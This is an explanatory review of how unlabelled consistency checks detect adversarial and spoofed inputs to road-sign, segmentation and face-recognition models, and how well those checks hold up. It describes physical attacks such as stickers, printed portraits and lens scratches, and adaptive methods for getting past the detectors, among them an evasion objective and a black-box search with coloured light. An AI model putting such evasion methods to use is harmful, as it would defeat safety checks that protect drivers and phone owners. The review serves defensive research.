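# Detecting spoofed and adversarial inputs to vision and face-recognition systems without labels

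## What the detectors look for and what "without labels" means

Cars, phones and passport gates process camera images with learned models, which are programs trained on many example pictures to do tasks such as naming a road sign or matching a face. An attacker can make such a model give a wrong answer with a sticker, a printed portrait, a beam of light or an altered image file. A detector is a separate program that checks each input and flags any that look suspicious. Its builders can train it on examples of attacks so that it recognises similar ones. They can also build it without attack examples, by having it test whether several measurements of an input agree with one another or whether the input resembles genuine data. The second approach is appealing because builders can't collect examples of attacks that haven't been invented yet.

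The best-known attack on a road-sign classifier uses only black and white stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck them on a real stop sign in a pattern that resembles graffiti. A classifier then classified the sign as a Speed Limit 45 sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. To design the pattern, they used a program that searched for a small change to the sign's surface, in printable colours, that would push the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer on average across photographs taken from many distances and angles. A first search over the whole sign found the most vulnerable areas, and a second confined the stickers to those areas.

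Eykholt's group had built the classifier itself, for images already cropped to the sign. A driving system first has to find the sign in the frame, as object detectors do. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites other researchers who tried the stop-sign stickers on object detectors of the time and failed to fool them. Eykholt's group later extended the method to one such detector.

Phones offer a cruder example. Speight's *Face recognition on phones easily fooled* reports that a printed photograph of the owner unlocked 133 of the 208 phones (64%) tested by the consumer organisation Which? since October 2022. The yearly share rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, then fell to 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that 92 of 133 phones still on sale (69%) failed in tests by the Consumers' Association. Apple's Face ID is much harder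 to trick because it projects thousands of invisible dots to map the depth of the face. Recent Google Pixel phones also do well using an ordinary flat image and better software, so a depth sensor helps but isn't essential.

These two deceptions differ in a way that affects every detector. The altered sign is an adversarial input, one that someone has changed on purpose so that a learned model gives a wrong answer. The stickers on it form an adversarial patch, a pattern confined to one region that makes a model err. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial inputs formally. Let f₁ be the model and f₂ a human observer. An altered version x* of an input x is adversarial if f₁(x*) ≠ f₁(x), f₂(x*) = f₂(x), and x* is close to x in the features that the human uses.

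The photograph held up to a phone is a spoof, or presentation attack, in which someone shows a face-recognition camera a picture, screen, mask or make-up to pass as another person or to hide their own identity. The face matcher correctly identifies the owner in the photograph, and the error lies in assuming that the owner is present. Other face matchers would produce the same match, so comparing their results cannot expose a plain photograph, though it may well expose a sticker.

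### Where an attack enters

Most published physical attacks change the scene in front of the camera. Attackers have put patches on signs and vehicles, posters on the road and printed patterns on clothing. Spoofs also change the scene, and *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020) lists many of them. An impostor can show a photograph on a tablet or print it, then bend the print to give it some depth or cut out the eyes and mouth so that his own blinking shows through. He can also replay a video or wear a mask, which may be anything from folded paper to silicone. People who only want to avoid recognition use make-up, scarves, sunglasses or plastic surgery.

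Other attacks act on the lens or the sensor. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera rather than the object. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used small scratches on the lens or its cover. When a headlight or a bright reflection shines through the scratch, a streak appears in the image. On a public set of driving scenes, this streak shifted the estimates of models that judge distance from a single image, making vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Without a bright light source, the lens just looks worn. If the light comes from the target vehicle, the streak moves with that vehicle from frame to frame, so a check for marks that stay fixed in the image would miss it.

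An attacker can interfere with a camera without touching it. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) mentions strong lights that blind the camera, lasers that change the apparent colour of a traffic light, and ultrasound that shakes the image stabiliser until the picture blurs. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) covers electromagnetic interference. In its camera model, the sensor converts charge into digital values and sends raw pixel data along cables or circuit-board traces to a processing unit, which then reconstructs a full-colour image.

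He et al. put all light that an attacker adds at the moment of capture into one class. For detection, it is more useful to classify the light by where it lands. A figure projected onto the road is part of the scene, so every nearby camera will record it. A laser aimed into one lens leaves the neighbouring cameras with a clean view, so comparing their images with the affected camera's can reveal the attack.

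An injection attack feeds false images into the system after the camera. The working draft of ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) describes it as replacing the captured sample with another one before the system extracts features. Its example is fake webcam software that plays a deepfake of the victim during an online identity check. The existing international standard on spoofs covers only attacks at the capture device, and the one for injection is still in development, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Experts quoted there warn that injection scales up far more easily than spoofing, because an attacker who gets data into the system once can repeat the attack many times. Attackers who alter images pixel by pixel also usually need access at this stage, since many of these changes are too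 faint for a camera to pick up from a printed copy.

Injection removes many of the cues that physical checks rely on. A stolen recording of a live person shows natural head movements and the three-dimensional shape of a real face, and its frames are consistent with one another. Only a test that ties the images to the present moment or to the particular device can detect it.

### Three meanings of "without labels"

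A label is a category that a person assigns to an example, such as "stop sign", "live face" or "attack". A detector described as working "without labels" may have been trained without labelled attacks, or without labels of any kind. The phrase may also mean only that the detector, once in service, does not need the correct answer for the input it is checking.

The last claim is the weakest, because nearly every practical detector satisfies it. A car has to read the sign at a junction because it doesn't already know which sign is there. Even an ordinary spoof detector satisfies the claim, although its makers train it on examples of both genuine and fake faces. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) broadly describes such models as two-way classifiers that sort faces into "bonafide" and "spoofing".

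| Detector | No labelled attacks in building it | No labels of any kind | No correct answer needed in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on live faces and spoofs | No | No | Yes |
| Motion measure with a threshold tuned on labelled spoofs | No | No | Yes |
| The same motion measure with a threshold set on live faces | Yes | Only if nobody had to sort the footage | Yes |
| Comparison of two sign classifiers | Yes | No, both learned from labelled signs | Yes |
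| Comparison of a sign reading with a surveyed map | Yes | No, the sign reader learned from labelled signs | No |

By the broadest definition, a detector is label-free if its builders used no examples labeled as attacks, even if they used many other labels.

The two motion measures in the table show how easily a detector can come to depend on labelled attacks. Ming and colleagues recount that in 2004 Li and co-workers measured how the frequency content of a face image, roughly its mixture of coarse and fine detail, changed over a video. A live face moves and changes more than a photograph, and a threshold on the measure separated the two. The measure requires no training, but someone has to choose the threshold. A developer who picks the value that best separates live faces from known photographs has used labelled attacks, even if only to set one parameter. Choosing among twenty candidate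 cues by their scores on a public collection of spoofs also uses labelled attacks, and is harder to spot in a published paper.

Setting thresholds on genuine data depends less on labels, but someone must still vouch that the data are genuine. That is a safe assumption for a month of ordinary driving video, but less safe for a million uploaded selfies. One-class training, in which a model learns only from genuine examples and treats anything far from them as suspect, requires the same assurance. Every evaluation also needs labeled attacks to measure how many the detector catches.

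### Scores, thresholds and the cues behind them

Most of these detectors compute a score s(x) for each input x, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. The builders score a collection of genuine inputs and pick a threshold τ that few of the scores exceed. For example, if they have 10,000 genuine inputs and will tolerate flagging 1% of them, they set τ so that 100 of the scores exceed it. In use, the detector flags x whenever s(x) > τ.

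This procedure fixes the false alarm rate in advance, provided that the inputs seen in deployment resemble the collection. The share of attacks caught remains unknown until someone tries some attacks, because it depends on how those attacks score.

The score itself usually comes from a consistency check, a test of whether two or more measurements that should agree on a genuine input do agree. The measurements may be the answers of two networks, the positions of a car in successive frames, or the views from two cameras. Video checks lean on three further notions:

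- Optical flow is the estimated movement of each image point from one frame to the next.
- A keypoint is a small distinctive region, such as the corner of a window, that a program can find again in another frame.
- Parallax is the difference in image movement between near and far points when the camera or the object moves. From a train, fence posts rush past while the hills behind them barely shift.

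Ming and colleagues report that Kollreider and co-workers used optical flow in 2005 to tell flat photographs from faces. When a person turns their head, the tip of the nose moves across the image differently from the ears, whereas all the points of a tilted photograph move as parts of one flat sheet. The check needs movement and enough visible detail to track, so it can't work on a motionless face or a blank wall. It also can't detect an attack that reproduces the motion of a real face, as a good mask does because its nose sticks out.

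### Measuring the errors

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine inputs that it wrongly flags. Raising the score threshold for flagging an input lowers both rates. Many authors report the AUC instead of a pair of rates for every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine input, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

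A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice. Suppose that 2% of genuine inputs, perhaps the ones in heavy rain, score higher than every attack, and that every attack scores higher than the remaining 98%. The AUC is then 0.98. Yet any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate down to 1% must be above the score of every attack, so the detector catches none of them. Even a 1% rate is high for video, because a camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,800 a minute, and 18 of those would set off a false alarm. The figure to look for in a paper is the true positive rate at a stated, low false positive rate.

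Research on face spoofs has its own names for these errors. BPCER is the share of genuine faces that the system rejects as spoofs, which is its false positive rate. APCER is the share of spoofs that it accepts as genuine. HTER is the average of these two rates, so an HTER of 5% can mean that the system rejects 5% of genuine faces and accepts 5% of spoofs, or that it rejects no genuine faces and accepts 10% of spoofs.

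The standard that defines the first two, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), requires a separate APCER for each "species" of spoof, meaning all the spoofs made with one recipe. In its example with ten species, one system catches 90% of all attacks by detecting every spoof of nine species and none of the tenth, so its APCER on its worst species is 100%. Another system catches 85% of each species, so its worst APCER is 15%. The standard rates the first system as less secure despite its better average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth recipe will get in every time.

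ISO/IEC also warns that error rates measured on one set of spoofs do not carry over to another. It estimates that, for fingerprints alone, tens of thousands of types of spoof could easily be defined from present materials, and that even testing all of them would not predict with certainty how a detector would handle the next new material. Label-free detectors avoid part of this problem because their builders never fitted them to a particular list of attacks, but their published detection rates still depend on which attacks the testers had available.

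Then there is the rarity of attacks. Take one attack in every 10,000 inputs, and a detector that flags 99% of attacks and 5% of genuine inputs. A million inputs contain 100 attacks, of which it flags 99. They also contain 999,900 genuine inputs, of which it flags 49,995. Out of 50,094 alarms, 99 are real, or about 0.2%. In general, with a share π of attacks among all inputs,

share of alarms that are real = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

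where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Catching every last attack would leave the result at 0.2%. What helps is a lower false positive rate, and for half the alarms to be real it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%, one genuine input in 10,000. To set a threshold that fine, the builders need many times 10,000 genuine inputs, or they will be placing it on the strength of one or two odd images.

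Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting can reduce the number of false alarms, but by less than multiplying the per-frame false-alarm rates would suggest, because rain or glare that affects one frame tends to affect the next. The harm from a false alarm varies widely. A phone that wrongly flags its owner's face can ask for a PIN, but a car travelling at speed has no such easy fallback when it wrongly flags a stop sign.

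### Attackers who know the detector

The calculation above treats the 99% as a fixed property of the detector, as if attackers would go on doing what they did in the test. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs with knowledge of the detector as well as of the model it protects. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues were not adaptive in this sense. Their search minimised the size of the change, the difficulty of printing it and the distance from the wanted wrong answer, and it contained no term for a detector. Adding one is simple on paper. If J measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants, he can search for an altered input x′ that minimises

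J(x′) + c × max(0, s(x′) − τ),

where the second term is a penalty that vanishes as soon as the detector's score drops below its threshold, and c sets how heavily the penalty counts.

A good consistency check makes this search harder because the same alteration must satisfy several measurements at once. Some of these, such as the geometry of a moving scene, depend on physical laws that the attacker cannot change. Experiments are needed to determine how much harder the search becomes.

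The attacker also doesn't need the detector's code. Cao and colleagues attacked a chain of three programs that checked a face for spoofing, then for image quality, and then for identity. They lit a printed portrait with coloured light, which a cheap smart bulb can supply, and chose the colour with a computer search that used only the spoof detector's decision to accept or reject each try. The portraits fooled the spoof detector more than 96% of the time and passed the whole chain 88% of the time. That detector was trained on labelled spoofs, so the result doesn't directly measure how label-free detectors would perform, but any detector that allows strangers repeated tries reveals the same kind of information. A detection rate measured on Eykholt's stickers, by contrast, covers only attackers who were not trying to get past a detector.

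## Comparing a model's answers on altered copies and parts of one image

A consistency check needs two measurements, and the simplest way to get the second is to run the same model on a slightly altered copy of the image, which requires no extra camera, second network or video. A small change may undo the effect of an adversarial image made on a computer, because the attacker's program adjusts the pixel values until that exact image produces the wrong answer. The model should still recognize the cat in a genuine photograph after slight blurring.

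### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) made simplified copies of each image, ran the classifier on the original and the copies, and flagged the image if the answers differed too much. They reasoned that image files hold far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the extra detail gives attackers more ways to fool it.

"Feature Squeezing" simplifies images in three ways. The first reduces the number of brightness levels. If a pixel's brightness is stored as a number between 0 and 1, a program can cut it to i bits by multiplying it by 2^i − 1, rounding to a whole number and dividing by 2^i − 1. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white, so an attacker who brightens a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 achieves nothing, because both values round to 0. The second, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated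 specks. It works well against attackers who change a few pixels drastically, where rounding often fails. The third, non-local smoothing, finds similar-looking regions across a wider area and averages them.

The classifier's output g(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The detector's score is the L1 distance between two such lists, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

s(x) = Σᵢ |gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x_squeezed)|.

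Suppose a sign classifier assigns probabilities of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", and (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) after the image is smoothed. The absolute differences are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.03, which add up to a score of 1.20. The score ranges from 0, when the answers are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of one class before squeezing and another after. With several squeezers, the detector keeps the largest score, on the assumption that different squeezers expose different attacks.

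Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only genuine images, aiming to flag no more than 5% of them. They set a separate threshold for each of three standard collections: MNIST (small greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They then tried up to eleven attacks on each collection, using 100 images per attack. The detection rates below count only the attempts that fooled the classifier.

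| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |
| Attacks flagged | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Genuine images flagged | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fast gradient sign attacks flagged | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |

The thresholds differ widely because squeezing hardly affects the model's answers on genuine digits but changes some answers on genuine colour photographs by more than half the possible range. The detector would flag the example's score of 1.20 at the CIFAR-10 threshold but not at the ImageNet one. On ImageNet, it flagged 8.3% of new genuine images against a target of 5%, which can easily happen when a threshold is set using about 450 images.

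The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, shifts every pixel by the same small amount in a single step. Feature squeezing missed most of these images in both colour datasets, yet it caught at least 98% of the images from several slower, more refined attacks on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that the fast gradient sign method makes changes too large for their squeezers to remove. Averaging over all eleven attacks hides this weakness, just as averaging over spoof types hides a type that always goes undetected.

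A false positive rate near 5% is also too high for most uses. To compare their detector with another one, the researchers adjusted its CIFAR-10 threshold so that it flagged only 1.28% of genuine images. Its detection rate for successful attacks then fell to 61.9%.

Feature squeezing is not entirely label-free. The classifier was trained on labelled images, as most are, and the threshold was set using only genuine images. But the researchers chose the combination of squeezers that detected the most attacks, so known attacks influenced the design. Someone without any attack examples could still have used the thresholds to rule out the worst squeezers. For instance, reducing CIFAR-10 images to one bit required a threshold of 1.9997, which would have shown that this squeezer ruins genuine images. It caught 1.3% of attacks.

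All eleven attacks altered image files. The stickers on Eykholt's stop sign cover whole blocks of the sign, so smoothing over a two-pixel window is unlikely to remove them. Squeezing also can't detect a plain photograph of a face, because the system matches the face to the same person before and after squeezing.

### Overlapping patches

Semantic segmentation models label every pixel in an image, marking which parts of a street scene are road, car or pedestrian. Attackers can change the entire map of labels. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) describes altered street images that made models produce label maps showing the outline of Hello Kitty, a single class everywhere, or a street with no cars.

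A segmentation model labels each pixel partly from its surroundings, and the researchers used this to build their detector. The detector cuts two overlapping square patches from a random place in the image, segments each one separately, and compares the labels in the area they share. The patches were 512 pixels wide and offset by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so they shared roughly 77% to 88% of their area. On a genuine image, the two sets of labels mostly agree, and they differ mainly along the edges of objects. On an attacked image, the labels in the shared area disagree because the attacker's changes lose much of their effect when the model receives only a patch of the image.

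The measure of agreement is the mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both patches assign to the class by the number that at least one patch assigns to it, then averages over the classes. For example, in a shared area of 100 pixels, the first patch might label 60 road and 40 car, and the second 50 road and 50 car, with 50 road pixels and 40 car pixels in common. Road scores 50/60, car scores 40/50, and the mean is about 0.82. In one illustration from the paper, a genuine street image scored 0.70 and four adversarial versions scored between 0.05 and 0.09. The detector averages the measure over K pairs of patches and flags the image if the result falls below the lowest agreement recorded on a set of genuine images.

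Xiao and colleagues tested the patch comparison on street scenes from Cityscapes and driving video from BDD100K, using two segmentation networks and two attack algorithms, DAG and Houdini. On Cityscapes, one pair of patches gave AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the network, attack and target. With five or more pairs, the AUC was 1.00 in every case. The paper presents these AUCs as detection results, but they do not give the false positive rate at a working threshold. A test with 500 genuine images is also too small to tell a false positive rate of zero from one of 0.1%.

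The researchers also tried a check closer to feature squeezing, called rescaling, which blurs the whole image, segments it again and compares the two label maps. Against attackers who ignored the detector, rescaling did about as well as the patch check, with AUCs of at least 0.95. They then attacked both methods with full knowledge of how the checks worked. For the Hello Kitty target, the AUC of rescaling fell to 0 on one network at the two stronger blur settings and on the other at the strongest, meaning that every adversarial image looked less suspicious than every genuine one. The patch check's AUC stayed at 1.00 with five or more pairs of patches.

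The researchers attribute the difference to randomness. An attacker can prepare for a blur because it is a single operation, but the detector draws new patches for each image. Their adaptive attacker had to make the alteration work on both the whole image and K randomly chosen patches. After 200 rounds of adjustment, the labels still differed on most other patches. They hypothesise that there are too many possible patches to prepare for, and they found that covering more of them made the attack much slower to compute.

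This is encouraging, but the same people designed the detector and the attack that failed against it. The check also takes a lot of computation, since 50 pairs means segmenting 100 patches for every image, although the results suggest that five pairs would be enough. It reveals little where a single class fills the view, because any two patches of empty road will agree. A printed pattern small enough to fit inside both patches could cause the same error in both, and the experiments did not test such an attack.

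### Comparing views inside the network

A detector can alter the network's internal description of an image instead of the image itself. Just before giving an answer, a typical classifier reduces an image to a list of a few hundred numbers, its activations. In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina averaged these lists over genuine images of each class to get one prototype per class. For a new image, the detector multiplies the activations and all the prototypes by a random matrix, which compresses 512 numbers to 16, and finds the nearest prototype. It repeats this with other random matrices and flags the image if too few of the results match the same class. For example, if eight matrices are used and 75% must agree, five matches for "truck" would be too few.

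The method relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which random compression to enough dimensions changes the squared distance between any two points by at most a factor of 1 ± ε. A genuine image should therefore stay nearest to the same prototype. The lemma guarantees this distance bound for k points in 8 log k / ε² dimensions. For ten prototypes and one test image with ε = 0.5, that is about 77 dimensions, but the researchers used 16. Their support for this setting is empirical, as they cite earlier experiments in which distances were preserved with far fewer dimensions than the lemma requires.

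For untargeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer, the AUCs were between about 0.92 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They were lower on the more varied photographs of mini-ImageNet, between 0.74 and 0.87. When attackers wanted a particular wrong answer on CIFAR-10, most AUCs were between 0.86 and 0.89, but for the fast gradient sign method they were 0.52 and 0.53, hardly better than chance.

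Drenkow and colleagues also rebuilt two earlier detectors to learn only from genuine images. The originals had also learned from labelled attacks, and without those examples most of their AUCs were close to 0.5. Published scores can therefore depend heavily on attack examples, though the comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage. With ten times as many genuine images, one of them rose to between 0.83 and 0.90. The researchers tested all the detectors only on pairs in which the classifier got the genuine image right and the altered one wrong. In use, a detector will also meet genuine images that confuse the classifier, and those may well cause false alarms. The attackers in the study knew the classifier but did not try to evade the detector.

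*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) describes Argos, a detector that redraws parts of an image to match the classifier's answer. An image-generating model keeps some rows of pixels and fills in later ones, choosing each pixel based on the pixels before it and the predicted class. If the class is right, the redrawn image resembles the original. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered "go straight" sign "go straight or turn right", and the redrawn versions mixed the two signs. Argos flags an image when the redrawn versions differ too much from the original and from one another. It is designed to detect an altered image only if the alteration has changed the classifier's answer. It can also flag some genuine images that the classifier got wrong, which is useful to an operator but counts as a false alarm for an attack detector.

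### Re-tests by attackers who know the detector

Such detectors have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, and adaptive attacks defeated all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. Six did significantly worse than originally reported even against attackers who did not know about the detector. Several had learned from labelled attacks, but others used statistical tests, randomness or blurring, and are similar to the checks above.

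Two of the detectors Carlini and Wagner tested caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about them, but every attack succeeded once the attacker took the detector into account. These attacks changed the image only about 10% more on average. On CIFAR-10, the images that got past the detectors still looked identical to the originals, so Carlini and Wagner caution against judging a defence only on handwritten digits.

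Feature squeezing was not among the ten, but its record against attacks is mixed at best. Warren He and co-workers (2017) reported an attack with a 100% success rate against an early configuration. Xu and colleagues repeated it on their final digit detector, which has a much lower threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer counted as success. Many of the resulting digits looked obviously tampered with. When the researchers limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate fell to 1%. With no such limit, varying the rounding cutoff at random cut the rate from 68% to 17%, but it rose to about 47% when the attacker allowed for the randomness. They did not run these tests on colour photographs, where the detector was already weaker.

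*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) then reported that stronger attacks could easily get past the combined detector with little visible distortion. *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and others, also broke published detectors in a further round of re-tests. Defenders and attackers can repeat this cycle indefinitely, and a new detector may be unbroken only because nobody has tried hard enough to break it.

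### Tramèr's reduction

Researchers can use a theorem to judge claims about a detector before anyone breaks it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though one too slow to use. Most researchers had assumed that detection was easier, since it only requires flagging an adversarial input, not classifying it correctly.

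The theorem treats the detector and the model it protects as one program, which either outputs a class or rejects the input. This program is robust at distance ε on a genuine image x if it gives the correct class for x and, for every altered image within distance ε of x, either gives the correct class or rejects. The distance can be any metric, such as the largest change to any pixel.

Now suppose an attacker sends an altered image x̂ that lies within ε/2 of x. The new classifier, which never rejects, works as follows:

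1. Run the detector on x̂. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not reject, and return the class it gives for that one.

The search always finds an accepted image, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds a different image x′, that image is also within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector either rejects an image that close to x or gives it the correct class. It did not reject x′, so the class it gives is correct. The new classifier is therefore right for every alteration up to ε/2.

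The same rule applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits one bit as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The second step makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the search may change each value by up to two levels in either direction, it covers as many as 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. For a neural network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted image among them.

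The theorem is still useful because the slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits current robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If he is right, and converting a detector would produce a classifier far better than the best known one, then either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or its claimed detection rate is wrong.

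He applied this test to 14 published detectors. To convert a paper's figures, he subtracted the false positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one detector on CIFAR-10, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves at least 56% of images handled correctly under attack. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 papers implied a classifier far better than any then known. Feature squeezing was one of them, though its margin was modest. Its ImageNet results implied 67% accuracy, compared with 54% for the best classifier.

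The inventors' measurements may still be correct. Most tested their detectors only on a fixed list of attacks, and Tramèr read those results as estimates of the worst case. Xu's group claimed its headline rates only for attackers unaware of the detector. The reduction makes it implausible that such published rates would hold against an attacker who knows the detector. It cannot be applied to papers that report only AUCs, because an AUC does not determine a specific pair of error rates. This excludes the main results for both the overlapping patches and the random subspaces.

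The theorem still allows a detector to be robust to changes up to twice as large as those the best classifier can withstand, and some detectors come close to this limit. Among defences with mathematically proven guarantees, one classifier was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. A separate detector, fast enough to run, reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

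The proof does not apply to adversarial patches, because researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and that measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality the proof depends on. It does not apply to spoofs either, because a photograph of a face is not a slightly altered image of a live face.

The test is also less informative for detectors that use more than the single image. AdvIT, a detector for video, uses neighbouring frames, and a second camera provides a view that the attacker may be unable to alter. The classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had neither, so their scores don't show how well such detectors can perform. Comparing different networks' answers on the same image adds no such information, because all the networks receive the same pixels.

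## Comparing different networks' answers on the same image

Comparing two networks' answers on the same image can expose an attack, because attackers usually target one network. A second network with different weights or a different task may still get the image right, or make a different mistake. Driving systems already run several networks on each frame, so comparing their answers adds little computation.

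### Matching boxes with masks

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the outputs of two kinds of network that look for the same things. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. An instance segmentation network does the same and also traces each object's outline, called a mask. The check pairs a detector's box with a mask if their names match and the detector's box overlaps the mask's box enough. For example, the area the boxes share may have to be at least half of the total area they cover.

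Suppose the object detector finds N_det objects, the segmentation network finds N_seg, and M of them match. The matched shares are M/N_det and M/N_seg, and the consistency score C is their harmonic mean:

C = 2 × (M/N_det) × (M/N_seg) / (M/N_det + M/N_seg) = 2M / (N_det + N_seg).

With 10 boxes, 8 masks and 7 matches, the shares of boxes and masks that match are 0.70 and 0.875, and their harmonic mean, C, is 14/18, or about 0.78. C stays close to the lower share, so if an attack makes the object detector report 100 boxes and all 8 masks match a box, C is only about 0.15. The check flags an image when C falls below a threshold. For one pair of networks, Chen and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.75 would flag some genuine images and one of 0.2 would miss some attacks.

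They tested the check on 1,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes that Xiao and colleagues also used. They paired each of six object detectors with each of five segmentation networks, making 30 pairs, and attacked each of the 11 networks in turn. The attack, projected gradient descent, changed the image in 40 small steps and could move each colour value by up to 16/255 of its range, which is fairly large. The attack cut one object detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects correctly, from 30.2 to 0.18.

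When the attacker targeted one network of a pair, the AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and above 0.95 for most. The best pairs reached 0.999. The paper also reports 99.9% as a detection rate, but not how many genuine images the check flagged at that setting.

A network's backbone is the large first part that turns pixels into features, before smaller parts draw the boxes or masks. The pairs with similar ResNet backbones and a similar overall design detected attacks best, even though attacks carry over easily between networks with similar backbones. The attack on the object detector above, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, also cut the precision of a segmentation network with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. Mask2Former, a segmentation network with a different backbone, fell only from 21.0 to 9.4.

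Chen and colleagues explain that the attack fools both networks, but in different ways. The attacked object detector reported far more false riders and motorcycles than its partner did, so few boxes matched. Their results suggest another cause. Similar networks agree more on clean images, so the gap between their clean and attacked scores is wider. Even on clean images, Mask2Former reports many objects that aren't there, so its pairs start from a lower score. The experiment does not separate these causes, and a better-trained network with a different backbone might do well.

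Weaker attacks were harder to detect and did less damage, but still enough to be a problem. At 4/255, a quarter of the full strength, the same object detector's precision fell by more than a third, from 30.2 to 18.7.

The researchers also tested the check on a road. They printed a stop sign with a pattern from ShapeShifter, a published attack on object detectors, and drove a test car towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the sign fooled the object detector but the segmentation network still found it, and the check logged an alert. This is evidence that the networks still disagree when the pattern is printed and seen through a real camera, but it comes from a single sign whose pattern targeted only one of the two networks.

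Both networks were trained on labelled images of objects. Setting the threshold requires only genuine images, but known attacks influenced the choice of the best pair of networks, as they did the choice of squeezers. A designer without attack examples could instead rank the pairs by their agreement on clean images, which would probably also favour similar backbones.

### Attacking both networks at once

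An attacker who knows about the check will try to fool both networks in the same way. Chen and colleagues built two such attacks. The joint attack maximises the sum of the two networks' errors. The adaptive attack adds a consistency term, which rewards similarity between the lists of candidate objects that the two networks produce before discarding duplicates. A weight β between 0 and 1 sets how much the consistency term counts relative to the errors.

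| Attack | Object detector's precision | Segmentation network's precision | Mean C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the object detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, with the consistency term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack brought the mean score more than halfway back to normal and still ruined both networks' answers. The AUC fell as β rose but was still 0.95 at β = 0.995. Chen and colleagues conclude that the check withstands the adaptive attack.

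The test supports a weaker conclusion than that. As in the test of overlapping patches, the defenders designed the attack themselves. Its consistency term rewards similarity between raw candidates, but the check counts matches among the final boxes, so the attack optimized a proxy for what the check measures. The paper acknowledges that the attack's design could be improved. Even with an AUC of 0.95, the check could miss many attacks at a low false positive rate.

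The test also seems to have covered only one pair. The precision figures in the table match only the combination of an object detector with a transformer backbone (PVT) and a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 backbone. Those backbones are dissimilar, while the pairs that scored 0.999 have similar backbones. An attacker might find it easier to push two similar networks towards the same wrong answer. Until someone tests this, the advice to pair similar backbones holds only for attackers who target one network.

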